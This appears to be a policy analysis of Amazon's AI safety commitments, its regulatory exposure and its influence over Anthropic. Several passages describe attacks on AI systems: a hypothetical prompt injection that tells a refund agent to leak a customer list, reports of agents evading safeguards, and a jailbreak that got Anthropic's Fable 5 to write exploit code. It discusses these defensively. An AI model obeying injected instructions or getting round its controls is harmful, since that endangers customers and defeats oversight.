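New York's RAISE Act, in its final form, largely follows California's law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Whether the Act covers Amazon again seems to depend on the company's undisclosed training figures, and the Act requires nothing of it before January 2027.

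Both state laws could be short-lived. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state laws with the EU's as of June 2026, notes that the US government wants a federal law to override the states' different rules. A federal law could be stronger or weaker than California's. Until Congress acts, other states may add their own requirements, as Illinois has done with SB 315.

#### The European Union

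Amazon faces greater legal risk in the EU. The AI Act places duties on every company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, with stricter duties for models that pose systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. By the same rough calculation, Ergo would reach that level if it were trained on about 30 trillion tokens, which is quite plausible for a model of its size. Publishing the weights would not exempt it from the stricter duties.

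Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing and following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission lists Amazon as a signatory. Signing is voluntary, but the Act binds Amazon whether or not it signs. For companies that sign, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code, which gives them more certainty about what regulators expect.

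The Code's chapter on safety and security requires much more than Amazon's framework does. A company with a model that poses systemic risk must send the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. It must also consider loss of control and harmful manipulation, two risks that Amazon's 2025 text leaves out. Amazon may already have sent the AI Office a fuller document, which could contain its most demanding safety commitments, but web searches found no public copy.

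Companies have until August 2027 to make older models such as Premier comply with the EU's duties, and Amazon is retiring Premier anyway. Nova 2 and Ergo came out after the duties took effect, so they get no such delay. The maximum fine is 3% of revenue, or about $19 billion based on Amazon's 2024 revenue of $638 billion. The Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum for a late document, but even a small fraction of it would be far larger than California's penalty. The EU is therefore the only one of these authorities that could impose a fine large enough for Amazon's leaders to notice.

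### How outside assessors have scored Amazon

Researchers have judged Amazon's openness and its promises several times since 2023. In one early review, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge gave a score of 58% to the safety policy Amazon wrote for the British government's 2023 AI summit. The reviewers praised its account of data-centre security but marked it down for offering no model cards or third-party audits. Amazon has since published model cards and hired outside testers, but it still has no independent audit of whether it follows its framework.

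Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index gives the longest record. It awards one point for each of 100 kinds of information that a developer discloses, from the sources of its training data to its rules for users. *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford HAI) describes the first edition, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers the latest. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked companies against eight promises on AI safety and security that Amazon and six others first made in July 2023. The table shows these results beside the score that Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon's framework.

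| Assessment | What it measured | Amazon's score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency index, October 2023 | 100 kinds of disclosure | 12 out of 100, last of 10 | Average 37 |
| Transparency index, May 2024 | The same 100 | 41 out of 100 | Average 58 |
| Transparency index, December 2025 | A revised set of 100 | 39 out of 100 | Average 41 |
| Wang and colleagues, evidence to the end of 2024 | 30 yes-or-no tests of the White House promises | 67%, joint fifth of 16 | Average 53% |
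| Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 | 65 criteria for safety frameworks | 18% | Median 18% |

Amazon's scores of 67% and 18% are compatible because they measure different things. Wang and colleagues, who gave the 67%, awarded a point for any adequate public evidence that a company had acted on part of a promise. Stelling and colleagues, who gave the 18%, held the written policy to a much stricter standard. In their assessment, Amazon scored slightly above the median on treating risks (23%) and governing them (22%), and below it on identifying them (11%). This is consistent with a framework that has good security but covers only three kinds of danger.

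A company can also score low on these assessments because it hasn't published what it does. Wang and colleagues' results imply that Amazon earned only one of the three points available for protecting model weights. Stelling and colleagues later gave it the highest mark of any company for security. Between the two assessments, Amazon had published its framework, which includes a detailed appendix on security. Its security may also have improved, but much of the change probably came from documenting its practices publicly.

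The transparency index is an even less direct test of whether Amazon keeps to its framework. Stanford CRFM gave Amazon points for disclosing its risk thresholds, its protections against theft and the stages of Premier's release. It gave none for risk evaluation, because Amazon published no figures for fairness, robustness or privacy, but those gaps have little to do with the framework. Amazon's score of zero for reproducibility is more relevant. The company keeps the code and prompts for its risk tests private, so nobody else can repeat them.

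Amazon's rise from 12 points to 41 on the index suggests that public rankings can push it to disclose more. Its score then fell to 39 under revised criteria, while OpenAI lost 14 points and Meta lost 29. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid the bottom of the index but have little reason to aim for the top. IBM scored 95, which shows that a developer can disclose much more than Amazon does.

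Nobody seems to be checking in detail whether Amazon has carried out its Seoul commitments. Stelling and colleagues credit it with publishing a framework, which was the easiest part to verify. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) also assesses whether companies have substantially put their frameworks into practice, partly by asking them, but Amazon is not among the eight companies it covers.

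The Future of Life Institute's main index, which grades companies from A to F, doesn't rate Amazon either. For the July 2026 edition, the institute chose nine companies based mainly on how their models ranked on a public leaderboard that April, their continued investment and their region. Amazon's models were too far behind. The institute surveys the companies it rates about whistleblowing, internal use of models and financial ties to outside testers, so Amazon hasn't been asked some of the most useful questions that anyone puts to AI developers. If Ergo's successor is as good as Amazon hopes, the institute will have reason to include Amazon.

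## What has Amazon said about catastrophic AI risk?

Since 2023 Amazon has acknowledged that advanced AI could help people build weapons or break into computers. It has said much less about whether AI systems could escape human control, and it seems to have taken no official position on whether they could cause human extinction. The charge that Amazon has said almost nothing about catastrophic risk is therefore unfair when applied to misuse, though it was mostly fair about loss of control until autumn 2026.

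### The record from 2023 to 2025

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, which called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, did not sign. Two months later Amazon and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. Amazon promised to have red teams test its models for national security dangers "such as bio, cyber, and other safety areas". It also promised to work toward sharing information about "dangerous or emergent capabilities", where "emergent" means that the abilities appear in a model without anyone planning them. The phrase could cover a model's ability to deceive people or resist correction, but Amazon gave no such example. It wrote more about fairness, privacy, copyright and hate speech.

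That autumn, the British government asked companies to describe their safety policies before its AI summit, including the conditions under which they would consider it unsafe to keep deploying or developing a model. Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) named no such conditions. Amazon said it assessed Titan, the family of models that preceded Nova, by asking whether a malicious person could do more harm with the model than with the internet alone, and concluded that Titan added no risk. That conclusion was probably right, since Titan was a weak model even then.

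Amazon included "controllability" and "alignment" in a long list of things it tested for, alongside items such as privacy and usefulness, but did not explain what it meant by them. It had joined the US National Science Foundation in a $20 million programme on fairness in AI, and the five recent papers it chose to describe were all about bias, fairness or privacy. The government had also asked about safety research, but Amazon described none on keeping powerful systems under control.

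In 2024 Amazon joined two bodies that work on severe risks. One was a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that developed ways to test models. Amazon gave the institute $5 million in computing credits and took a particular interest in better testing before deployment. The other was the Frontier Model Forum, which Amazon joined in May. David Zapolsky, Amazon's head of global public policy, promised there to help "advance the science, standards, and best practices" of AI safety, but he did not name a specific danger. Amazon first did so in February 2025, when it published its framework, which described "severe risks" from weapons, hacking and automated AI research.

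Jassy has mostly discussed AI as a business. In his April 2024 letter to shareholders, he wrote that generative AI might be the largest technological change since the cloud, and perhaps since the internet, and described the products Amazon could sell at each level of the industry. Shareholder letters are meant to discuss the business, so this one is weak evidence of his views on AI's dangers. In June 2026 he privately raised concerns with senior US officials about security risks in Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026).

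Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and executive chairman, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in December 2023 that AI was more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, though he said people who worried might be right. This was his own opinion, and Amazon has not adopted it as policy.

### What Amazon has asked lawmakers for

Amazon has consistently favoured uniform rules, preferably based on the voluntary commitments it has already made. In February 2024, an AWS policy director told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the company hoped to see the White House commitments "internationalized" (openparliament.ca, 2024). Amazon made a similar case that July in a post by Zapolsky, asking the United States and its allies to agree on "guardrails" that would reduce risk, work across borders and promote competition (PYMNTS, *Amazon Calls for Development of Global Rules for Responsible AI*).

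*Assessing Amazon's Call for 'Global Responsible AI Policies'*, by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, argued that Amazon's call did not go far enough. The group welcomed Amazon's expertise in writing standards but objected to letting any trillion-dollar company judge whether it had met them. It wanted outside evaluators to decide, backed by laws with financial penalties. Amazon's framework, published six months later, still left the decision with Amazon's own leaders.

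Amazon's lobbyists also worked against state laws, which is the strongest evidence that its low profile was not simple neutrality. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the US Senate to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. A company can reasonably prefer one federal law to fifty state laws, but Congress had no federal safety law ready, so the ban would probably have blocked California's SB 53 and left Amazon's framework voluntary.

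### Amazon joins the slowdown debate

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on leading AI companies to slow down. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes the essay's main proposals. AI companies would give outside evaluators offices, badges and laptops so that they could watch safety work. Governments would regulate the companies and help them coordinate, and democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states, including China.

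Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI supported him. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia rejected a coordinated slowdown and argued that each company should set its own pace. 李 (2026) reported in *亚马逊首次公开回应AI安全争论* that President Trump called the safety fears a "hoax".

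Amazon did not join the argument until 17 September, when a spokesperson, Tom Parnell, sent reporters a statement. "We don't see it as a choice between progress and safety," he wrote, as quoted by Deccan Chronicle. He said that companies should release models only when they were ready and safe, which required rigorous testing and strong safeguards, and that "there are risks if that doesn't happen collectively". He also expected the industry to work with governments on suitable protections, according to IT之家's *亚马逊：AI模型必须经过严格测试，确认足够安全才能发布* (2026), but he did not call for a slowdown.

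Parnell's advice to the industry was close to what Amazon's framework already required of the company. Both the advice and the framework concern the release of finished models, while Amodei was mainly worried about how fast companies were developing new ones.

The word "collectively" separates Amazon's position from Zuckerberg's and Huang's. If safety depends on what everyone does, a careful company can't protect the public by itself, which is a good argument for common rules. Parnell did not draw that conclusion, endorse a particular law, offer outside evaluators a place inside Amazon or specify which risks he had in mind. Amazon chose to email a statement, which can't be expected to contain much detail, while Nadella and Zuckerberg wrote publicly under their own names.

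### Garman's case for engineering

Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, gave a much fuller answer on 23 November in a 1,300-word blog post. *Amazon's AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches* (Bensinger, 2026) quotes its main arguments. Garman began with AWS's experience of selling computing to strangers. He argued that customers trust a cloud company because its engineers build systems that control outcomes "regardless of what's running inside them", not because it promises to mean well. He wanted companies to treat AI agents the same way.

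His most concrete rule was that an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer. Permissions determine which files a program can open and which actions it can take. He also said developers should stress-test these controls, because AI sometimes acts in unexpected ways, and monitor their models continuously. He compared a kill switch to a car's emergency brake. Drivers are glad to have one, but they rely on the ordinary brakes and steering to stay safe on every trip.

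Garman also warned that "hype" about AI safety could distract leaders from building software that behaves responsibly. Bensinger then paraphrases him as saying "that might include halting production of new models", even if competitors released theirs without proper tests. If Garman meant that a responsible developer might have to stop, he went further than Amazon's framework, which contains no commitment to halt development. The paraphrase is ambiguous, though, and a remark in a blog post does not bind the company.

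The post was partly an advertisement, since AWS sells the controls that Garman recommends. That does not make the recommendation wrong. Moore (2026), in *'Get the foundation right'*, noted that Garman urged companies to be bold in deploying AI, and interpreted the post as an attempt to play down fears. Kelly (2026), in *Trust and security top of mind*, reported that a week after the post Garman opened AWS's annual conference with a strategy for agents built around security, governance and monitoring.

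| Date | Statement | Severe risks that Amazon named | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Biological and cyber threats; "dangerous or emergent capabilities" | None |
| Autumn 2023 | Submission to the UK summit | Help for malicious users | "Controllability" and "alignment" in a list of test topics |
| February 2025 | Safety framework | CBRN weapons, hacking, automated AI research | No threshold |
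| September 2026 | Spokesperson's statement | Unspecified "risks" | None |
| November 2026 | Garman's post | Agents that act in unexpected ways | Permissions, monitoring and a last-resort brake |

Garman's post is the closest Amazon has come to publicly discussing loss of control. He treated it as a problem for the businesses that run agents, and did not discuss any threat to humanity in the passages Bensinger quotes.

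### What tight permissions can and cannot do

Permissions work well against accidents and deception in ordinary business software. Suppose a shop lets an agent read orders and issue refunds of up to $100, with a limit of 20 refunds an hour. A fraudster sends a complaint with hidden instructions telling the agent to email out the customer list and refund every order. The agent may try to follow them, but it has no access to the list, and the shop can lose at most $2,000 an hour until someone notices. The same limits apply if the agent is faulty or has harmful goals of its own. The main strength of Garman's approach is that it works without checking an AI system's goals, which nobody can yet do reliably.

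But companies find it hard to limit permissions, as Amazon learned from its own coding agent, Kiro. LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that changes made by Kiro triggered outages at AWS after engineers let it work with little oversight. AWS disputed this. A spokesperson told The Stack that an interruption in December 2025 affected a single service, AWS Cost Explorer, and happened because an engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". AWS called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue" and began requiring a colleague's review before anyone could change live systems.

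If AWS is right, the incident supports Garman's general point but also exposes a weakness in his minimum rule, that an agent should have no more permissions than its operator. Kiro apparently met that rule, but the engineer using it had too many permissions. Amazon has as much experience with access controls as any company, so most of its customers will make this mistake more often.

Permissions do far less to prevent misuse, because the person operating the agent sets them. A criminal who wants to attack a hospital will give an agent every permission he has. With weapons, the answer itself may be dangerous, since a chatbot that can't open files could still explain how to make a nerve agent. Amazon also can't impose Garman's controls on people who download Ergo, which it released eight days after his post.

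Very capable agents might also defeat the controls themselves, which are software. A model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos might find a flaw in the system meant to contain it. Bensinger mentions reports from earlier in 2026 that groups of agents had worked together to break into computer systems and evade safeguards. Emergency measures matter most when ordinary controls have failed. Tight permissions would still make an escape harder and give people more time to notice, but they would not guarantee that the agent stayed contained.

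The hardest case is an AI company that uses agents to build its next model. The agents need access to valuable code and large amounts of computing power, and the company intends to use what they make. A hidden flaw in the new model could pass every permission check, because the agents were allowed to write the code. People would have to find it by examining the work, which gets harder as the agents become more skilled than their reviewers. Garman's advice to test and monitor helps here, but limiting access does not solve the problem.

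Garman also argued against relying on kill switches, which few of his opponents favor. Amodei did not propose it. His September plan was mostly about outside evaluators, regulation and cooperation between companies, and a company could adopt all of that along with Garman's controls. Engineering can make each agent safer, but that doesn't determine how fast companies should build stronger ones.

### Why Amazon has kept a low profile

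Amazon's models have trailed the field, which probably explains part of its silence. IT之家 noted that they are not usually seen as direct rivals to the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic or the leading Chinese developers. Journalists and politicians have more reason to question the companies with the most dangerous models, and Amazon has less first-hand experience of such models to report. But a company can speak without having leading models. Nvidia's chief executive joined the September argument even though his company is best known for chips.

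Amazon may also have kept quiet to avoid worrying its business customers. Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* put AWS's sales at roughly $150 billion a year, and a bank deciding whether to use AI agents may not want to hear its supplier speculate about extinction. Garman's post fits this explanation, since he wrote mainly about what companies should do to deploy agents safely. But no public evidence shows that this was Amazon's motive, and Anthropic often warns about AI risk while selling to many of the same businesses.

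Amazon's ties to rival laboratories are well documented, but whether they affect its public statements is conjecture. Calling for a slowdown would have put Amazon at odds with Meta, whose models it sells, and publicly rejecting one would have done the same with Anthropic and OpenAI, in which it has invested. A slowdown might also reduce demand for Amazon's computing power. Parnell's statement avoided offending any of these companies, as one would expect if the ties mattered, but one would expect the same from an ordinary corporate press office.

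Like Amazon, Microsoft runs a huge cloud business, serves companies and has close ties to OpenAI, yet Nadella publicly gave his opinion on pacing. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, published an essay of his own. Amazon could therefore have spoken publicly too, although its commercial position made silence convenient.

There is better evidence that people at Amazon approach AI risk as security engineers. Amazon's 2023 submission to the British government already listed least privilege, the rule that people get only the access they need, among its main security principles. Amazon also hoped for "methods of provably enforcing constraints on the exercise of an AI's capability". In January 2026 Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer who works on agent safety, expressed the same idea in the title of a personal post, *Agent Safety is a Box: Keep a lid on it* (Brooker, 2026). In June an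 AWS researcher named Deoras told Fortune (2026) that he wanted agents to try out their ideas in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they could fail without damaging live systems. Garman's post continued a view that Amazon had held for at least three years. This view explains the way Amazon talks about risk, but not why it talks about it so little.

Some of Amazon's leaders may also sincerely doubt that catastrophe is likely. Bezos's remark and Garman's complaint about hype support this. Forward Future's *AWS CEO Matt Garman on Agents, Infrastructure, and the Future of AI* described Garman as "skeptical of doomer narratives", and Newton (2026), in *Why Amazon is hiring 11,000 junior employees*, thought he might be the most "full-throated optimist" in a series of interviews. But both interviews were largely about work and jobs, and a person can expect AI to create jobs and still fear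 that it will escape control. Jassy's private talks with officials suggest that he takes at least the danger of AI-assisted hacking seriously.

The explanations best supported by what Amazon's people have said are the security engineer's view and a general optimism about AI. The commercial explanations are plausible and probably partly true, but they are inferred from Amazon's incentives rather than from any known decision to keep quiet.

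### Quiet work and public warnings

There is a good case for working quietly. Public warnings take little effort, and people often dismiss them as marketing because calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful. A warning from Amazon would seem especially suspect because Amazon has invested so much in Anthropic, which wants the slowdown. Better default settings on AWS can protect thousands of companies whose managers don't read essays about AI risk. Amazon's study of whether its model helped people plan radiological attacks also gave other developers a method and some numbers, which most warnings don't provide.

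Working quietly also lets a company take specific problems to the people who can fix them. If Jassy knew of a way to misuse a model, telling officials was more responsible than describing it publicly. Amazon's work through the Frontier Model Forum and the AI Safety Institute could be valuable for the same reason, although outsiders see only part of it.

Nobody outside Amazon can tell whether the company has thought hard about loss of control over AI and found the danger small, or has not thought about it much. Amazon's lobbying is also easier to see than the reasons for it. When its lobbyists oppose state laws and its leaders don't explain how they would handle the worst risks instead, lawmakers can fairly suspect that the company mainly wants fewer rules.

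Amazon's silence also affects what other people believe. In September 2026 the president of the United States was calling the danger a hoax, while several of the people who build the most capable models were calling it urgent. Amazon hosts leading models, so it knows something about how customers use AI and how often they misuse it. It could have used this knowledge to support or challenge the warnings. Either would have been more useful to the public than a statement that models should be safe before release, which almost nobody disputes.

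In late 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed an open letter against what they called a "warp-speed approach to AI development", Fierce Network reported. They were willing to say publicly that the company was moving too fast, though its leaders were not. Their concerns were democracy, jobs and the environment, so the letter is not evidence that Amazon's staff fear extinction.

Amazon could continue its technical work and also publish how likely it thinks loss of control is, what evidence would change its view, and under what conditions it would support a slowdown. This would not reveal a dangerous technique or a customer's secrets. It might annoy a partner or worry some customers, but Amazon is large enough to withstand that.

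## How much influence does Amazon have over Anthropic's safety decisions?

Amazon has almost no formal power over Anthropic. Its shares in Anthropic carry no ordinary votes, it has no board seat, and a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the directors. Amazon has more practical influence, because Anthropic needs its computing power and reaches many customers through AWS. But Amazon's actions are publicly known to have changed how Anthropic protects a model only once, in June 2026, when Andy Jassy warned US officials about a weakness in Anthropic's newest model and the government then forced Anthropic to act.

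### What Amazon has invested

Amazon announced its first investment in Anthropic in September 2023, when the startup was two years old. Amazon made its early investments through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares.

| Date | Investment | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $1.25 billion, with an option to add $2.75 billion | $1.25 billion |
| March 2024 | The remaining $2.75 billion | $4 billion |
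| November 2024 | $4 billion, in instalments | $8 billion |
| April 2026 | $5 billion, plus up to $20 billion if Anthropic and Amazon reach commercial milestones | $13 billion |
| By the end of June 2026 | A further $5 billion | $18 billion |

News reports in June, including GeekWire's, gave the total as $13 billion, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) cites $18 billion from Amazon's filing for the second quarter of 2026. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* reports the $10 billion that Amazon invested that quarter. Amazon therefore seems to have added another $5 billion soon after the April payment, possibly as the first part of the conditional $20 billion.

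Neither company explained the milestones in April. Anthropic published the contracts in October with its S-1, the filing a US company makes before selling shares to the public. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Amazon's funding depends on units of computing capacity, but Anthropic had blacked out the amounts. The conditions he describes cover chips and money but do not mention safety.

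According to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026), Amazon's April deal valued Anthropic at $350 billion, although other investors had invested at a $380 billion valuation in February and were offering more than $800 billion by April. In return, Anthropic pledged to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. The S-1 puts the commitment at no less than $110 billion by April 2036.

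Anthropic went public on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). Trading opened at $111.50 and briefly took the company's value above $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

Anthropic projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of its stock after its IPO and Google 13.7% (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026)). At the offering price, which values Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, Amazon's stake would be worth about $220 billion. This estimate is rough because the valuation includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued.

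Amazon's accounts imply a larger stake. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that Amazon valued its holding at $238.7 billion at the end of September, with $146.2 billion in notes, or about $79.44 for each share they could become, and $92.5 billion in preferred stock, or about $56.40 a share. Dividing each amount by its price per share gives a total of about 3.5 billion shares, which would be worth roughly $290 billion at $83 each. The 14.7% may leave out notes that will not convert into shares immediately. Anthropic's contracts also cap Amazon's ownership at 12%, so the cap and the projection presumably measure ownership differently.

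By any of these figures, Amazon's $18 billion investment has grown more than tenfold, so Amazon would lose far more from a disaster at Anthropic than it originally invested.

In February 2026, Amazon committed up to $50 billion to OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, according to Machine Herald (2026), an automated news site that relied on a Yahoo Finance report. Amazon's commitments to Anthropic total at most $33 billion, if the second $5 billion payment counts towards the conditional money. Amazon can profit whichever laboratory does better, so it depends less on Anthropic and has less reason to protect it from every setback.

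### Votes, directors and the Trust

Most companies give shareholders votes in proportion to their shares, so an owner with 14.7% would usually have some say over who runs the company. Anthropic divided its stock into five classes to prevent this, and offered only one to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out who can vote on what.

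| Class | Holder | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| F | A company owned by Anthropic's seven founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
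| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |

Amazon's Class N shares have the same economic rights as Class A, but Amazon can't vote them. They generally become voting shares if Amazon sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, but even a buyer who took the whole stake couldn't outvote the founders.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to balance profit against Anthropic's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and their expertise is supposed to cover AI safety, national security and public policy. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that the Trust will do much for safety. He thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Their ability to do so is a good reason to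 worry about how well anyone can restrain Anthropic's founders, but it gives Amazon no extra power. Before the flotation, some observers feared that Amazon and Google might hold enough stock to override the Trust themselves.

Amazon has no seat on Anthropic's board. When it completed its first investment in March 2024, it said it would not take one.

A contract can give an investor rights that its shares do not, such as a right to see test results before a launch. Anthropic blacked out large passages of its published contracts, so outsiders can't rule out such a clause. But the rule it used allows it to black out only information that it considers immaterial to investors. A right for Amazon to delay or veto a model would be hard to call immaterial, so the contracts probably do not contain one.

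Competition authorities in Britain and the United States have examined the partnership, but neither determined how much influence Amazon has over Anthropic's safety decisions. In September 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that it could not investigate the deal as a merger. Anthropic's British sales were below the £70 million that the law then required, and the two companies' overlapping business did not meet the alternative threshold of a 25% market share. The CMA therefore did not need to decide whether Amazon had "material influence" over Anthropic's policies, the lowest level of control that counts under British merger law. The decision mainly reflects how small Anthropic's British business was in 2024, though some people take it as proof of Anthropic's independence.

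In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had gained various rights to be consulted, to exercise some control or to have some exclusivity. The AI developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud, and the partners could get sensitive technical and business information. The staff warned that these terms could make it harder for a developer to switch suppliers. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, and they described most of the terms too generally for readers to tell which rights Amazon had. The partnerships have also changed considerably since then.

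### Computing power, chips and customers

Amazon's practical influence comes mostly from supplying scarce computing capacity. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, including those in Project Rainier, a very large computing cluster that Amazon said in April 2026 would also help to build future versions of Claude. Anthropic badly needs more capacity. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, which turned the previous quarter's operating profit into a loss. AWS, by contrast, had already sold all its capacity for the year and could have found another buyer.

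In theory, Amazon could slow down a training run by delivering chips late. But it has contracts to honour, it wants to show other customers that Trainium works, and a delay would damage its own investment. Anthropic also has other suppliers. It has committed $895.4 billion to computing, including about 12% to AWS and slightly more, about $121 billion, to Google. AWS is not very dependent on Anthropic either. Anthropic's pledge to AWS averages about $11 billion a year, or 6% of AWS's annualised third-quarter revenue of $184 billion (Amazon, 2026).

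Amazon has less leverage over Anthropic through money than through chips. The milestones for Amazon's remaining investment seem to concern computing capacity, and Anthropic could do without the cash. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its IPO, which raised tens of billions more.

Bedrock is probably Amazon's easiest way to influence Anthropic's safety decisions. More than 100,000 organisations run Claude there. Cloud marketplaces supplied about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though this includes sales through Google and Microsoft as well as Amazon. If Amazon thought a new Claude model was unsafe, it could presumably decline to sell it or ask for stronger safeguards first. It could do this without votes, a court case or interrupting a training run. Anthropic would still have its other sales channels, but some of its largest customers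 buy all their software through AWS and might choose a different model.

Amazon has commercial reasons to favour both speed and caution. It earns more when Anthropic releases popular models quickly, because its stake gains value and customers use more computing. But it also runs data centres that hackers would like to break into, so it has a strong interest in keeping dangerous cyber abilities away from criminals. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

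Anthropic has taken several positions that its investors had reason to dislike. In early 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose, because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The government then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and defence contractors could no longer use Claude in Pentagon work. In September Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, which Amazon did not endorse. These cases suggest that Amazon doesn't dictate Anthropic's policies. They are weaker evidence about smaller decisions, such as when to launch a model or how strict to make a filter, which the two companies could settle in private.

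### How Jassy's warning took Fable 5 offline

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to Mythos, a model that was unusually good at hacking. The group, called Project Glasswing, was supposed to fix important software before criminals got similar tools, and Amazon was one of its twelve launch partners. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Fable 5 strong safeguards against misuse and offered it to everyone, including AWS customers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners.

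Amazon's researchers tested Fable that week and found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. On Thursday 11 June, Jassy was on a call with White House officials that had been scheduled for some time to discuss another subject. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), he mentioned the finding, and the officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He described the jailbreak but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models.

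Their account, which comes from people familiar with Amazon, makes the warning sound almost accidental, but other reports suggest it was more deliberate. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a written report. At least five other companies contacted the administration that evening or the next morning. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. These accounts could all be true, since officials may have wanted Amazon's opinion, heard about the jailbreak on the call and then asked for the report.

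On Friday the government told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. Anthropic's side says it got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes but didn't include any details of the threat. Officials say they spent hours asking for cooperation first. At 5:21 p.m. the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control order, a legal restriction on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners. The order required Anthropic to get government approval before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

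This was the first time the US government had used export controls to stop a commercial AI model that the public was already using. Amazon's report triggered the order, but officials were already uneasy. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out. Officials were also annoyed that Anthropic had allowed about 50 more organisations to use Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications firm they suspected of having ties to China.

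### What Amazon had found and when Anthropic knew

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest public description of Amazon's report. Using the jailbreak, the researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that Anthropic tested on writing the exploit code could do it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model from the previous year.

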